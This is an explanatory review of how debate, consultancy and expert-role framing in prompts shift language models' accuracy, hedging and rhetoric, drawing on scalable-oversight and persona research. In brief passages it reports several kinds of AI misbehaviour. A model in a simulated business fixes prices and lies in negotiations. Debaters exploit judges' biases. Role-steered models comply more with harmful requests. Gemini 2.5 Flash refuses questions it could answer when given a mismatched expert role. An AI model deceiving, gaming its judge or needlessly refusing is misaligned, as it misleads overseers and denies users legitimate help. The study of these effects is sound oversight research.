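# How debate, consultancy and role framing in prompts changes the accuracy, hedging and rhetoric of language models

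## What counts as a genre cue, and how debate and consultancy work

A genre cue is any wording in a prompt that indicates what kind of text or exchange the language model is producing. For example, a prompt can present the same question as a neutral query, a debate, a case to argue for a fixed side, or a job for an expert or a lawyer. Researchers study genre cues because these cues may change whether the model's answers and claims are true, how much it hedges (weakens its claims with words like "may" or "it is unclear"), and which rhetorical tactics it uses.

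Take a question with a known answer: which city lies further north, Rome or New York? Rome does, by a little over one degree of latitude. A user can put this to a model in at least four ways:

- The user asks the question and adds nothing.
- The user writes "You are an expert geographer" and then asks the question.
- The user tells the model that it is a debater, that it must argue for New York while a second model argues for Rome, and that its goal is to convince a judge.
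- The user tells the model that it is a consultant, that it must argue for New York with no opponent present, and that its goal is to convince a judge who will ask it questions.

If the consultant's text is more confident and less accurate than the plain answer, the cause might be the word "consultant", the order to defend New York, or the instruction to convince somebody.

### Six cues that prompts bundle together

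The differences between the four prompts come down to six cues:

- The named genre is the word for the exchange, such as "debate" or "consultancy".
- The role is the kind of person the model should answer as, such as a lawyer or a physicist. An instruction of this sort is a role prompt; many papers call it a persona prompt.
- The assigned side is a position the model must defend whether or not it would endorse it.
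- The stated goal is what the model should achieve, for instance persuading the judge.
- Style rules govern tone, length, structure and quotation.
- The audience is whoever will read the text, and what they know.

Prompts in debate experiments tend to contain all six. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, with prompts written for GPT-4. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) introduced open debate and mostly used Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5.

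| Cue | Michael and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named genre | A game of debate or of "Consultation" | A debate, or a question-answering task with a consultant | A debate, or a game of consultancy |
| Role | An intelligent AI system acting as debater or consultant | Expert debater or expert consultant | Expert debater or expert consultant |
| Assigned side | One answer, which the model may never concede | One answer | One statement, which the model may never concede, plus a broader belief on which its arguments must rest |
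| Stated goal | Convince the judge | Persuade the judge; for the consultant only, winning comes before absolute honesty | Persuade the judge; for both roles, winning is the primary objective |
| Style rules | Casual and concise, with quotations from a story | "Scholarly yet assertive", at most 150 words a turn | Logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric, at most 100 words a turn |
| Audience | A judge who cannot read the story | A judge who cannot see the source article, or who may know less than the model | A judge, with no description of what the judge knows |

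The row on goals shows a problem with comparing debate and consultancy. In the prompts of Kenton and colleagues, the two conditions differ both in whether there is an opponent and in whether the model is told that honesty comes second. The row on style matters for hedging, because an instruction to sound assertive could lead a model to drop "perhaps" whether or not the prompt contains the word "debate".

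To learn what one cue does, an experimenter has to vary it and hold the others fixed. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this for the role. They collect real conversations in which a user gave the model a role and then a task, and write two versions of each, one with the role and one without it. Both versions have the same task, language, length and output constraints. They discard a pair if the role-free version still contains traces of the role. This design isolates the role only in the first turn, because a simulated user then writes follow-up questions that depend on the earlier turns of each conversation.

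### How a debate runs

In research on supervising AI systems, a debate is an exchange in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. The judge is the person or model that reads the arguments and decides which answer is right, usually knowing less than the debaters. Irving and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, in the hope that an opponent would expose false claims that the judge could not catch alone. (Other researchers use the word for cooperative discussion, in which several models exchange drafts to improve a translation or a piece of mathematics.)

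Michael and colleagues ran debates with human debaters as well as with GPT-4. The human debates follow these steps:

1. Both debaters read a short story. The judge does not, and sees only a question about the story and two possible answers, one of them correct. The judge writes down a starting probability for each answer.
2. Each debater receives one of the answers at random. Both write opening statements without seeing each other's.
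3. The judge, debater A and debater B then take turns. A speech has at most 750 characters, and up to 250 of these can be highlighted quotations, which the judge knows to be verbatim.
4. On every turn the judge updates the probabilities, which the debaters can see, and chooses whether to continue. The probabilities at the end are the verdict.

The judge's score is

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the final probability on the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. This formula rewards candour. If the judge really believes that one answer has probability $q$ and reports $p$ for it, the expected value of the first term is $q\log_2 p + (1-q)\log_2(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = q$. The second term makes long debates costly: one more round costs about as much as the difference between ending at 83% and ending at 80% on the correct answer. Each debater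 scores $\log_2$ of the probability that the judge puts on that debater's own answer, so a person defending the wrong answer gains by misleading the judge. For GPT-4 the prompt has to do the work of this incentive, since the model debates without any training on the score.

Kenton et al. and Carro et al. use a simpler version with three rounds. Both models write at the same time in each round, and the judge picks an answer after reading the finished transcript. Before each argument, Kenton et al.'s debaters also write private reasoning that the judge never sees. Khan et al. (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, call a protocol "interactive" when the judge takes part throughout and "static" when the judge only reads.

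In some tasks, the judge is at a disadvantage because the experimenter hides a source text from them, as with the short story. In others, everyone sees the same question, but the judge is a weaker model or a person without the relevant expertise, as in the Rome and New York example. Experimenters often add a baseline called direct question answering, in which the judge answers without help.

### How a consultancy runs, and why the consultant is wrong half the time

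In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent. The judge still sees both answers and may question the consultant. Michael and colleagues double the consultant's limits, to 1,500 characters a turn with 500 of quotation, so that the judge gets as much argument per round as in a debate. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the judge questions the consultant between rounds but does not question debaters, so the two conditions differ in more than the missing opponent.

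The experimenter makes the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues draw the side at random for each session, while Kenton and colleagues run every question twice, once for each answer. This design makes more sense if consultancy is seen as a model of a training problem than as a way to get advice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model is trained on people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training rewards answers that merely sound true. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case variant of that situation, in which the experimenter sets up the dishonest case explicitly instead of leaving it to arise by accident.

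The even split also keeps the comparison with debate fair. If the consultant could choose which answer to defend and chose correctly 90% of the time, a judge who always agreed would score 90% without providing any supervision. In a debate, each answer has one advocate, so the judge has no single advisor to defer to. With a 50/50 consultant, a judge who always agrees scores 50%, and any higher score has to come from the judge's reading of the arguments.

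### Assigned side and open choice of side

When the choice of side is open, the model picks the position it then defends. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) describes this as a training procedure. The expert model picks an answer and justifies it, a non-expert estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, and that estimate becomes the expert's reward. After training, the answer the expert picks is the final answer. Roger argues that if true answers are easier to defend convincingly, even a model with bad intentions does best in training by choosing them.

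A commenter on the post objected to the condition, arguing that a judge who hears only one side may find a proof that the square root of 3 is rational as plausible as a proof that it is irrational, and needs an opponent to point out the difference. In another reply, a researcher on the earlier consultancy experiments defended the 50/50 assignment as a tool for comparing methods of supervision, saying that nobody meant it as a way to answer questions in practice.

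Kenton and colleagues study open choice differently, by reusing runs with assigned answers instead of writing a new prompt. They ask the consultant model the question directly, then keep only the assigned consultancies in which the assigned side matches its direct answer. They do the same for open debate and call the debater on the matching side the protagonist. The prompts in the "open" runs therefore still assign the model an answer. The comparison can show what happens when a model argues for the answer it would have given anyway, but not what happens when a prompt lets it choose.

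A protocol's name doesn't reliably show how it works. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a proposer writes an answer and a critic takes a stance on it. In the paper's "opening-only consultancy", the judge sees the proposer's answer with no advocacy after it. This is closer to grading an ordinary response than to judging a consultant ordered to defend New York.

### Three things called accuracy

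Papers on these set-ups use "accuracy" to mean three different things: whether the model's own answer is right when it is free to choose, whether the claims in its text are true, and whether the judge reaches the right answer.

Even in the small example of whether Rome or New York is farther north, true claims don't guarantee a correct verdict, and the model's own answer may differ from the side it argues. A consultant assigned New York can truthfully say that the city has colder Januaries than Rome and much more snow, and a judge could easily reach the wrong answer as a result. The same model, asked plainly a minute later, may say Rome. A debater assigned Rome may falsely claim that the city is at 45 degrees north (it is at about 42), and the judge may reach the right verdict because of that claim. Readers therefore can't infer the model's own answer from its assigned side, and it would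 be a mistake to score the consultant's "New York" as an error of knowledge.

The truth of claims is the hardest of the three to measure, since somebody has to check each one. An easier substitute is to look for unsupported specificity, meaning concrete details such as statistics, names or citations that have no basis in the prompt. Ji and colleagues look for such details without searching for evidence outside the conversation, and they say that the score does not establish falsehood. An unsupported latitude for Rome, for example, may be correct. They use a separate checklist to score whether claims about the subject are correct. Neither score would detect the problem with the snow argument, which misleads through its selection of facts even though every sentence is true.

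Judge exploitation complicates judge accuracy. It means winning the verdict through the judge's systematic errors instead of correct argument. Carro and colleagues, like many others, call this judge hacking. For example, if a judge tends to favour whoever quotes more, a debater can win by quoting more, whether its answer is right or wrong.

### How researchers measure hedging, confidence and rhetoric

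A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim or marks uncertainty. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) sorts hedges into phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps", modal verbs such as "might", approximators such as "sort of", and openings such as "it appears that". The simplest way to measure hedging is to count the words in a text that appear on such a list.

Which terms belong on a list of hedges is a matter of judgement. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) merged two earlier collections into a list of 536 terms and had three reviewers label them. The reviewers agreed substantially (a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They marked 386 terms as adding uncertainty, 104 as neutral and 46 as adding certainty. The last group includes "definitely", which would be counted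 as a hedge in a raw count of all the terms on the list.

The main weakness of word lists is that they ignore context. Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, gives examples from interviews with the investor Ray Dalio. A list of emphatic words scores "never absolutely totally confident" as highly certain, though the speaker is expressing doubt. It also counts "certain" in "a certain body" as a mark of confidence, and misses how "sort of" weakens "clear". Of the 547 Dalio sentences that the list had marked as certain, a language model classified 223 as hedged or neutral. The examples are persuasive, but Chen checked the classifier only against a second model, by comparing overall correlations, so the exact share depends on how accurate the first model's classifications are.

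A person or a model can instead rate the whole sentence, which avoids the problem of context. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) has a model read a statement and estimate, from its hedging words, the probability that it is true. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) collects up to 180 model scores for each hedging phrase and fits a distribution to them, so that "probably" gets a spread of values instead of one number. It also gives the models reference values to keep their ratings close to human perception. The weakness of using a model as the rater is that it may correctly rank "almost certain" above "unlikely" but still assign numbers that human readers would not.

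Stated confidence is a probability or rating that the model gives for its own answer or its chance of winning. It is easy to collect but hard to interpret. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier work by Harsha and colleagues, which found that models reported near-maximum confidence whether their explanations were good or bad. If confidence is near the maximum in every condition, it can't show much effect from framing. Ratings are also hard to compare across studies because the scales differ. Carro and colleagues ask judges for a rating from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100, while the human judges of Khan and colleagues give a confidence between 5% and 95%. A rating of 50 on the first scale means moderate confidence, but on a scale of probabilities between two answers it means the judge considers both equally likely.

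Rhetorical tactics need ratings because a word list can't detect whether a speaker dodged a question. Ji and colleagues have a model mark checklist items as passed or failed, then convert the pass rate to a score from 1 to 5. For most qualities, they write the checklist from the request without the role and apply it to the responses with and without the role. For style, they write it from the request with the role and score only that response, so the style scores have no baseline. Pattern searches are an alternative for narrow features, but they have the same faults as word lists. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) used one to find answers in which the model names its role, and the search wrongly matched "just as an athlete" and missed "As your M&A lawyer".

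People can also rate tactics. After each session, Michael and colleagues asked debaters to score both sides from 1 to 5 on factual accuracy and on how well they used the available evidence. They asked judges how compelling each side's evidence was. Everyone answered after seeing the correct answer, so a judge who had just learned that one debater was defending a falsehood may have remembered that debater's evidence as weaker than it seemed at the time.

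## Why a cue about genre or role might change what a model says

Suppose a model answers the Rome and New York question with fewer hedges once the prompt contains the word "debate". Three explanations could account for this:

- Character selection: the model infers from the prompt what kind of writer is speaking, and continues the text as that writer would. A debate cue makes advocates more likely, and advocates hedge less.
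- Instruction compliance: the model does what the wording asks and no more. Hedging falls if the prompt asks for assertive prose, and the word "debate" does little by itself.
- Inferred incentives: the model works out what will win with this judge, and drops its hedges if the judge seems likely to reward confidence.

A user who wants the model to hedge again would rename the task if the cue makes the model adopt a character, rewrite the style rules if the model is complying with them, and describe a different judge if the model is responding to incentives.

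### Character selection as a formula

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of documents, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers adjust it with example conversations and ratings until it behaves as a helpful assistant. Character selection starts from the fact that the pretraining documents have different authors, so a good guess about the author improves the prediction of the next word. As a formula:

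$$P(\text{text}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{c}P(c\mid\text{prompt})\;P(\text{text}\mid c,\text{prompt})$$

Here $c$ ranges over the possible characters. $P(c\mid\text{prompt})$ is the weight of character $c$ given the prompt, and $P(\text{text}\mid c,\text{prompt})$ is how likely that character is to write the text given the prompt.

Here is an invented example with only two characters. Before any cue, advocates have a weight of 10% and neutral explainers 90%. A debate cue is 20 times likelier to come before an advocate's text than before an explainer's. The odds of 10 to 90 therefore become 200 to 90, and the advocates' weight rises to 200/290, or about 69%. Suppose explainers hedge 40% of their sentences and advocates 10%. The expected share of hedged sentences is

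$$0.9\times 40\%+0.1\times 10\%=37\%$$

before the cue, and

$$0.31\times 40\%+0.69\times 10\%\approx 19\%$$

after it. Neither character has changed its habits, but hedging has nearly halved.

The result depends heavily on the starting weight. If advocates begin at 1%, the same cue lifts them only to about 17%, and hedging falls from about 40% to 35%. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) sets out the reasoning behind the formula but doesn't measure how much pretraining text is advocacy and how much is inquiry, so the 10% starting weight is a placeholder. Measuring those shares would settle the starting weight only for a base model, because post-training changes the weights.

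The formula holds for any model because it is the law of total probability. Character selection adds the claim that a cue works mainly through the weights $P(c\mid\text{prompt})$. Compliance and inferred incentives work through the other factor, because the same assistant writes differently when the prompt gives it different instructions or implies a different judge.

### Evidence that models infer who is writing

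Andreas tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia. One third of its authors believed one set of propositions, one third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles with no author labels. By the fifth token (roughly, the fifth word) of an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type, it produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

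For larger models, he uses TruthfulQA, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of answers were truthful with a default prompt. The share rose to 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of these prompts contained facts that would help with the test questions.

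The rise to 58% is weaker evidence for character selection than it looks. The Professor Smith prompt describes the author's wish to answer truthfully as well as the author's role, so a model that was only following the stated goal would improve too. The fall is harder to explain as compliance because, as Andreas describes it, the harmful prompt contains false claims but no instruction to make more of them.

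In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) ask how a model could tell true text from false without labels. They propose that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style, and that the model learns to recognise these sources as a group, which they call a persona.

In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers to predict whether Alpaca, a small instruction-tuned model, would answer a question truthfully. The classifiers used only the model's internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it reads) on the question, before it answered. The best classifier reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 65%. This is better than chance but far too low to identify a persona reliably.

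In another, they fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which concern unrelated facts:

| Training | Truthful, by automated judge | Truthful, by human raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% |
| Ordinary trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 24% | 15% |

Since the training facts could not help with the test facts, Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training changed which persona the model adopts. They also note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so the model may simply have learned that "no" is often the right answer. On 83 questions from another collection of misconceptions, training on true answers only raised truthfulness from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, a clear drop.

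In their most informative experiment, they trained small networks from scratch on arithmetic equations, each labelled with the source that wrote it. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. In one version of the data, an honest group of sources used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, while the other sources used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each source was truthful about different operators, so there was no honest group. The networks reliably generalized a source's honesty to a new operator only when the data contained an honest group. Without one, a network could give false answers even for the most truthful source.

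Joshi and colleagues then checked what the network computes before it answers. Whichever kind of source the equation named, classifiers could recover the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79%, compared with at most 48% for an unrelated control answer. The network apparently computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the source. If large models do the same, a debate cue could change which answer a model gives without removing the other from its internal state. Whether they do is very uncertain, because the networks in this study have only four layers and receive the source as an explicit label.

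Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a model in conversation to a player in a game of twenty questions who never picks an object and only gives answers consistent with the earlier ones. The model similarly holds a distribution over characters and narrows it as the dialogue goes on. This suggests that a model in a debate should become more of an advocate with each round, since its earlier speeches become part of the evidence about who is speaking. But the paper is about base models, and nearly all debate experiments use post-trained models.

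### Whether post-training leaves the other characters in place

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic, argue that a language model learns a distribution over personas during pretraining. In their account, post-training updates that distribution by treating each training example as evidence about what the character they call "the Assistant" is like. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt can shift it further.

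Marks and colleagues point to cases where narrow training changes behaviour broadly. A model trained to write insecure code may start to express a wish to harm people, and one trained to use archaic names for birds may state that the United States has 38 states. Both results make sense if the training changed the model's estimate of who is speaking. Marks and colleagues say they don't know how complete this account is. They also warn that researchers may find it easier to interpret the representations that a model keeps from pretraining, which would bias the evidence in favour of the account.

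Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed map of these characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles and averaged the internal activations for each role. In all three models, the roles differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to roles like evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The models' default behaviour was close to the consultant end.

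Lu and colleagues also tested what happens when a model's activations are pushed along this direction. Pushing them away from the Assistant's end made the models more likely to adopt a role fully. When prompted to act as an economist, Qwen 3 32B normally answered a question about its origins by naming the laboratory that developed it. After the push, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. The direction also exists before post-training. When they pushed base models towards the Assistant's end, the models increasingly described themselves as therapists or consultants.

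This evidence is suggestive but indirect for debate and consultancy. If a consultant is already close to the default Assistant, the word "consultant" shouldn't move a model very far. "Lawyer" shouldn't either, since Lu and colleagues place lawyers near the same end, even though lawyers' work includes arguing for an assigned side. "Zealot" should move a model further, at least in the two of the three models where it is among the roles least similar to the default. But the direction measures how Assistant-like a response is, and a model could stay at the Assistant's end and still stop hedging.

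Lu and colleagues also have a result that sits awkwardly with the idea of steadily accumulating evidence. The content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous response. A debate cue that the user repeats every turn may therefore matter more than one at the start of a long exchange. (The latest message also reflects the conversation before it, so the two influences are hard to separate.)

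Role and genre cues may work partly through the same mechanisms inside a model. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examines a set of internal features, nearly all of which are almost inactive when a model writes as the Assistant. Turning these features up or down moved the model between the Assistant and role-played personas. The paper suggests that this switch relies, at least partly, on whatever separates the Assistant from story-telling. If so, "you are a lawyer" and "this is a courtroom speech" could have similar effects, even though one names a role and the other a genre.

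### The challenge from tuned models' style

Work on the style of tuned models counts against a simple version of character selection, in which a debate cue retrieves the way people write in debates. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Brown and colleagues compare the grammar and rhetoric of human and model text. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), they gave six models the first 500 words of human texts, asked for the next 500, and measured 66 linguistic features. The opening 500 words are a much stronger genre cue than one word, because they are a long sample of the genre itself.

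In his notes on *LLM style*, Reinhart says that the models favour a dense, academic style even after a prompt taken from fiction or a television script. The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses (such as "holding the letter, she left") two to five times as often as people did, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives 1.5 to 2 times as often. A classifier trained to tell whether a text came from a person or from one of six models was right 66% of the time, where guessing would give about 14%. The published version, *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), reports that the differences are larger for instruction-tuned models than for base models, and that they persist in larger models.

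*ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) finds that ChatGPT differs from people in how its style varies between registers, and that prompting reduces some of the stylistic differences only slightly. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with models contained about half as many pronouns as essays by unaided people, and 33% more adjectives. The paper interprets this as a loss of argument from personal experience, which human debaters often use.

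These results are compatible with character selection, since a cue can move a model away from its usual style without making it write exactly as humans do in that genre. But they do mean that a fair test should compare a model's debate text with its own neutral text, because comparing it with human debate speeches mixes the effect of the cue with the effect of post-training.

They also expose a weakness in the formula. Anyone can make it fit the data by adding a new character, such as "the Assistant imitating a television script", with whatever habits are needed. The explanation makes predictions only if researchers identify the characters independently, as Lu and colleagues try to do, before they look at the effect of the cue.

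### Instruction compliance

Instruction-following can explain such changes without assuming that the model imitates different kinds of writers. Many of the prompts in debate experiments ask for the behaviour that researchers then observe, such as an assertive tone or a refusal to concede. A model that follows these instructions will hedge less and defend false claims whether or not the exchange is called a debate.

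Some of Lu and colleagues' observations fit this view well. When given roles such as lawyer, the unmodified models typically kept their identity and introduced themselves as language models that could provide legal advice. This looks like an assistant doing a job for the user rather than a lawyer character replacing the assistant.

A training method called inoculation prompting gives indirect support. As Marks and colleagues report, a model trained on insecure code does not become broadly malicious if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. They compare it to a child who plays a bully in a school play and learns to act, where a child praised for real bullying learns to bully. An order to argue for New York resembles the school play. A model that obeys it may still be the ordinary Assistant, so its false claims would tell us little about a change of character. (The method concerns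 what a model learns from training, however, and what happens within a single prompt may differ.)

Compliance alone doesn't explain the choices that instructions leave open. "Argue for New York" doesn't specify how many sentences to hedge or whether to invent a statistic, so the model needs some other basis for deciding. It could use a guess about the judge or the habits of people who argue, though the latter is a form of character selection. In a variant of the compliance view, role prompts trigger a general instruction-following mode, but this still doesn't explain where the unrequested details come from.

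### Inferred incentives

On the incentive account, the stated goal and the description of the judge cause most of the change in what the model says. An instruction to "convince a judge who cannot read the story" implies that the judge can't check most of the model's claims. Omitting a weakness or stating a guess as a fact might then help the model win, even though nobody asked for either. Kenton and colleagues let their debaters write private reasoning, where a model could plan such tactics, but a model could also behave strategically without writing a plan down.

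Marks and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked to run a simulated business and maximise profits, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. The model chose these tactics itself to meet the goal it was given. But character selection can also explain this case, if the prompt made a ruthless businessman the most likely character.

Marks and colleagues also describe a "router" view, in which incentives and characters could work together. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch between personas until one holds the user's attention, even though no persona has that aim. A model trained to win debates might learn to pick whichever persona the judge believes. They present the router as a possibility, not something they have observed. A router that picks personas to win debates would also have to come from training to win, which Michael and colleagues'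 GPT-4 never had.

### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Ordinary debate prompts bundle too many cues to separate the three explanations. Changing one cue at a time would produce different results under each:

| Change to the prompt | Character selection predicts | Instruction compliance predicts | Inferred incentives predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add only the word "debate", with no side, goal or style rule | Hedging falls | Little change | Little change, unless the word implies a judge who likes confidence |
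| Keep the debate prompt and add an order to mark uncertainty | Hedges return, but other habits of advocates remain | Hedges return, and nothing else changes | Hedges return only as far as they seem safe with the judge |
| Change only the judge, from one who likes confidence to one who penalises overclaiming | Little change | Little change | Hedging rises |
| Give the model an open choice of side | The model picks the side an advocate would pick | The model picks the answer it gives to the plain question | The model picks the side this judge will believe more easily |

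Letting the model choose its side may be the most revealing of these cases. Suppose the prompt mentions that the judge has lived through several New York winters but has visited Rome only in July. A compliant model that has learned that Rome is farther north should still choose Rome. A model that follows incentives might choose New York, because this judge will find it easier to believe. Character selection makes a less definite prediction, since it depends on how often real advocates defend the popular side over the true one.

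If a debate cue reduces hedging and also brings unrequested changes in pronoun use, sentence structure and tone, a change of character is a more plausible explanation than obedience to one instruction. To judge the size of such shifts, researchers could adapt the method in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), which compares a model's stylistic shift with the normal variation between two consecutive passages written by people. Lu and colleagues report a similar effect on harmful behaviour. They gave Qwen 3 32B a role and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The further the role had moved the model from the Assistant, the more often it complied, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The model may still have been following the role prompt, which remained in the conversation, since a model told to be a demon might treat harmful answers as part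 of the role.

Another way to test for character selection is to sample many answers to the same debate prompt. In the invented example, the 19% is an average over texts with hedging rates of either 10% or 40%. If character selection works like this, the answers should fall into distinct groups, whereas an instruction to be assertive should shift all of them together. The groups may well overlap, though, because real writers differ by degrees.

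Researchers can also intervene inside the model while keeping the prompt fixed. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) provides a template, using games in which a player chooses, for instance, how much money to share. It finds a direction $x$ in the activations that corresponds to a trait, and replaces the activation $a$ at one layer with

$$\tilde{a}=a+\beta x,$$

where a positive $\beta$ pushes the model towards the trait and a negative one pushes it away. It then records how strongly the text expresses the trait, where the activations lie along $x$, and what the model actually chooses. For debate, $x$ could be the difference between the average activations for advocates' text and for explainers' text. If character selection is right, a negative $\beta$ under a debate prompt should bring back the hedges along with an explainer's other habits. If only the hedges return, the direction probably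 encodes assertive wording and not a character.

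## Role prompts and accuracy on questions with known answers

The role is the easiest cue to test on its own. An experimenter asks a model questions with known answers, with and without a role prompt such as "You are a lawyer", and compares how many it gets right. The model has no assigned side in these tests, so accuracy here means whether its own answer is right.

Early results were mixed. Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, had a model choose a fitting role for each question in 12 sets of reasoning problems. The roles raised GPT-4's average accuracy on six arithmetic sets from 91.1% to 92.3%, but Llama 3 did worse with a role on 7 of the 12 sets. Such averages can hide many changes to individual answers. On one set of algebra problems, the role corrected 15.75% of the answers and made another 13.78% wrong.

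In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, with 162 roles ranging from lawyer and ecologist to mother and AI assistant. They gave nine open models from four families 2,410 questions from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to law. They compared prompts that gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") or to its audience ("You are talking to a lawyer") with a control prompt that contained only the question.

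No role beat the control by a significant margin. Most made no difference, and some lowered the score. Matching the role to the subject raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, or one question in 250. Assigning the role to the model's audience worked slightly better than assigning it to the model itself.

Zheng and colleagues also picked the best role for each question after seeing the results, which raised accuracy a lot. A gain would be likely even if the roles only added noise, because 162 attempts at a four-option question will often include a correct one. When they trained classifiers to predict the best role in advance, the classifiers did hardly better than random choice, and for Qwen they did worse.

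Roles have some effect beyond that of simply rewording the prompt. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) compared 162 roles with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". In all seven models they tested, behaviour varied more across the roles than across the paraphrases.

### What an expert role ought to do

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, ask what a role should do before measuring what it does. Let $M(p,T)$ be a model's accuracy on task $T$ under role $p$, and $M(\varnothing,T)$ its accuracy with no role. The advantage of a role is

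$$\mathrm{Adv}(p,T)=M(p,T)-M(\varnothing,T).$$

They set three requirements:

- An expert in the subject of the task should have an advantage of zero or more.
- Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, should have no effect. The measure is the lowest advantage among a group of irrelevant roles.
- Relevant details should have the expected effect, so that a graduate outscores someone with only primary schooling. The measure is the rank correlation between the expected and the observed order of the roles.

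The study tested nine open models on 27 tasks. Expert roles met the first requirement on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did best. With moderately specialised expert roles, it improved on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none. With very specialised expert roles, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many.

Across all the models, the significant gains came from roles that another model had written after reading the question, such as "expert in Minoan civilization". Fixed roles like "expert in history" brought no significant gain. A role written for one question can reveal the question's topic, and that hint may have helped more than the role itself. Testing a prompt that names the topic without assigning a role would separate the two effects.

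The models often failed the second requirement. Irrelevant names or colours had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of tasks, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. The measure uses the worst of twelve noisy scores, which will usually fall below the baseline, so it exaggerates the problem somewhat. But irrelevant details also significantly lowered average accuracy. A drop in accuracy under "You are an expert" may therefore have nothing to do with expertise, since "Your favorite color is green" can lower accuracy too.

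On the third requirement, the effects mostly went in the expected direction but were small. Each step up in education added 0.7 percentage points, each step in specialisation 0.8, and each step towards the right field 0.2.

### Matched experts, mismatched experts and toddlers

In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested six commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a science test on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score 65%, and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. They ran every question 25 times under each prompt because a model's answer can change from run to run.

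The expert prompts described the model as a "world-class expert" in a field that matched the question, was close to it or was unrelated to it. Three other prompts described a layperson, a young child and a toddler. The system prompt already called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the baseline was not quite neutral.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably improved any model's accuracy, even when the expert's field matched the question's. The only significant gain came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer as a young child, which raised its accuracy by 9.8 percentage points. Basil and colleagues treat this as a quirk of the model. With so many combinations of role and model, chance alone would produce a few significant results.

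On MMLU-Pro, Basil and colleagues found that no expert role significantly improved accuracy for five of the six models, and they counted nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved with all five expert roles, including by 8.9 percentage points with the engineering expert. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain.

When prompted to act as an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 runs per question, typically citing a lack of expertise. It seems to have followed the role instruction too literally. If the grader counts refusals as wrong answers, the score falls even though the model may be able to answer correctly.

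### Evidence that expert roles do harm

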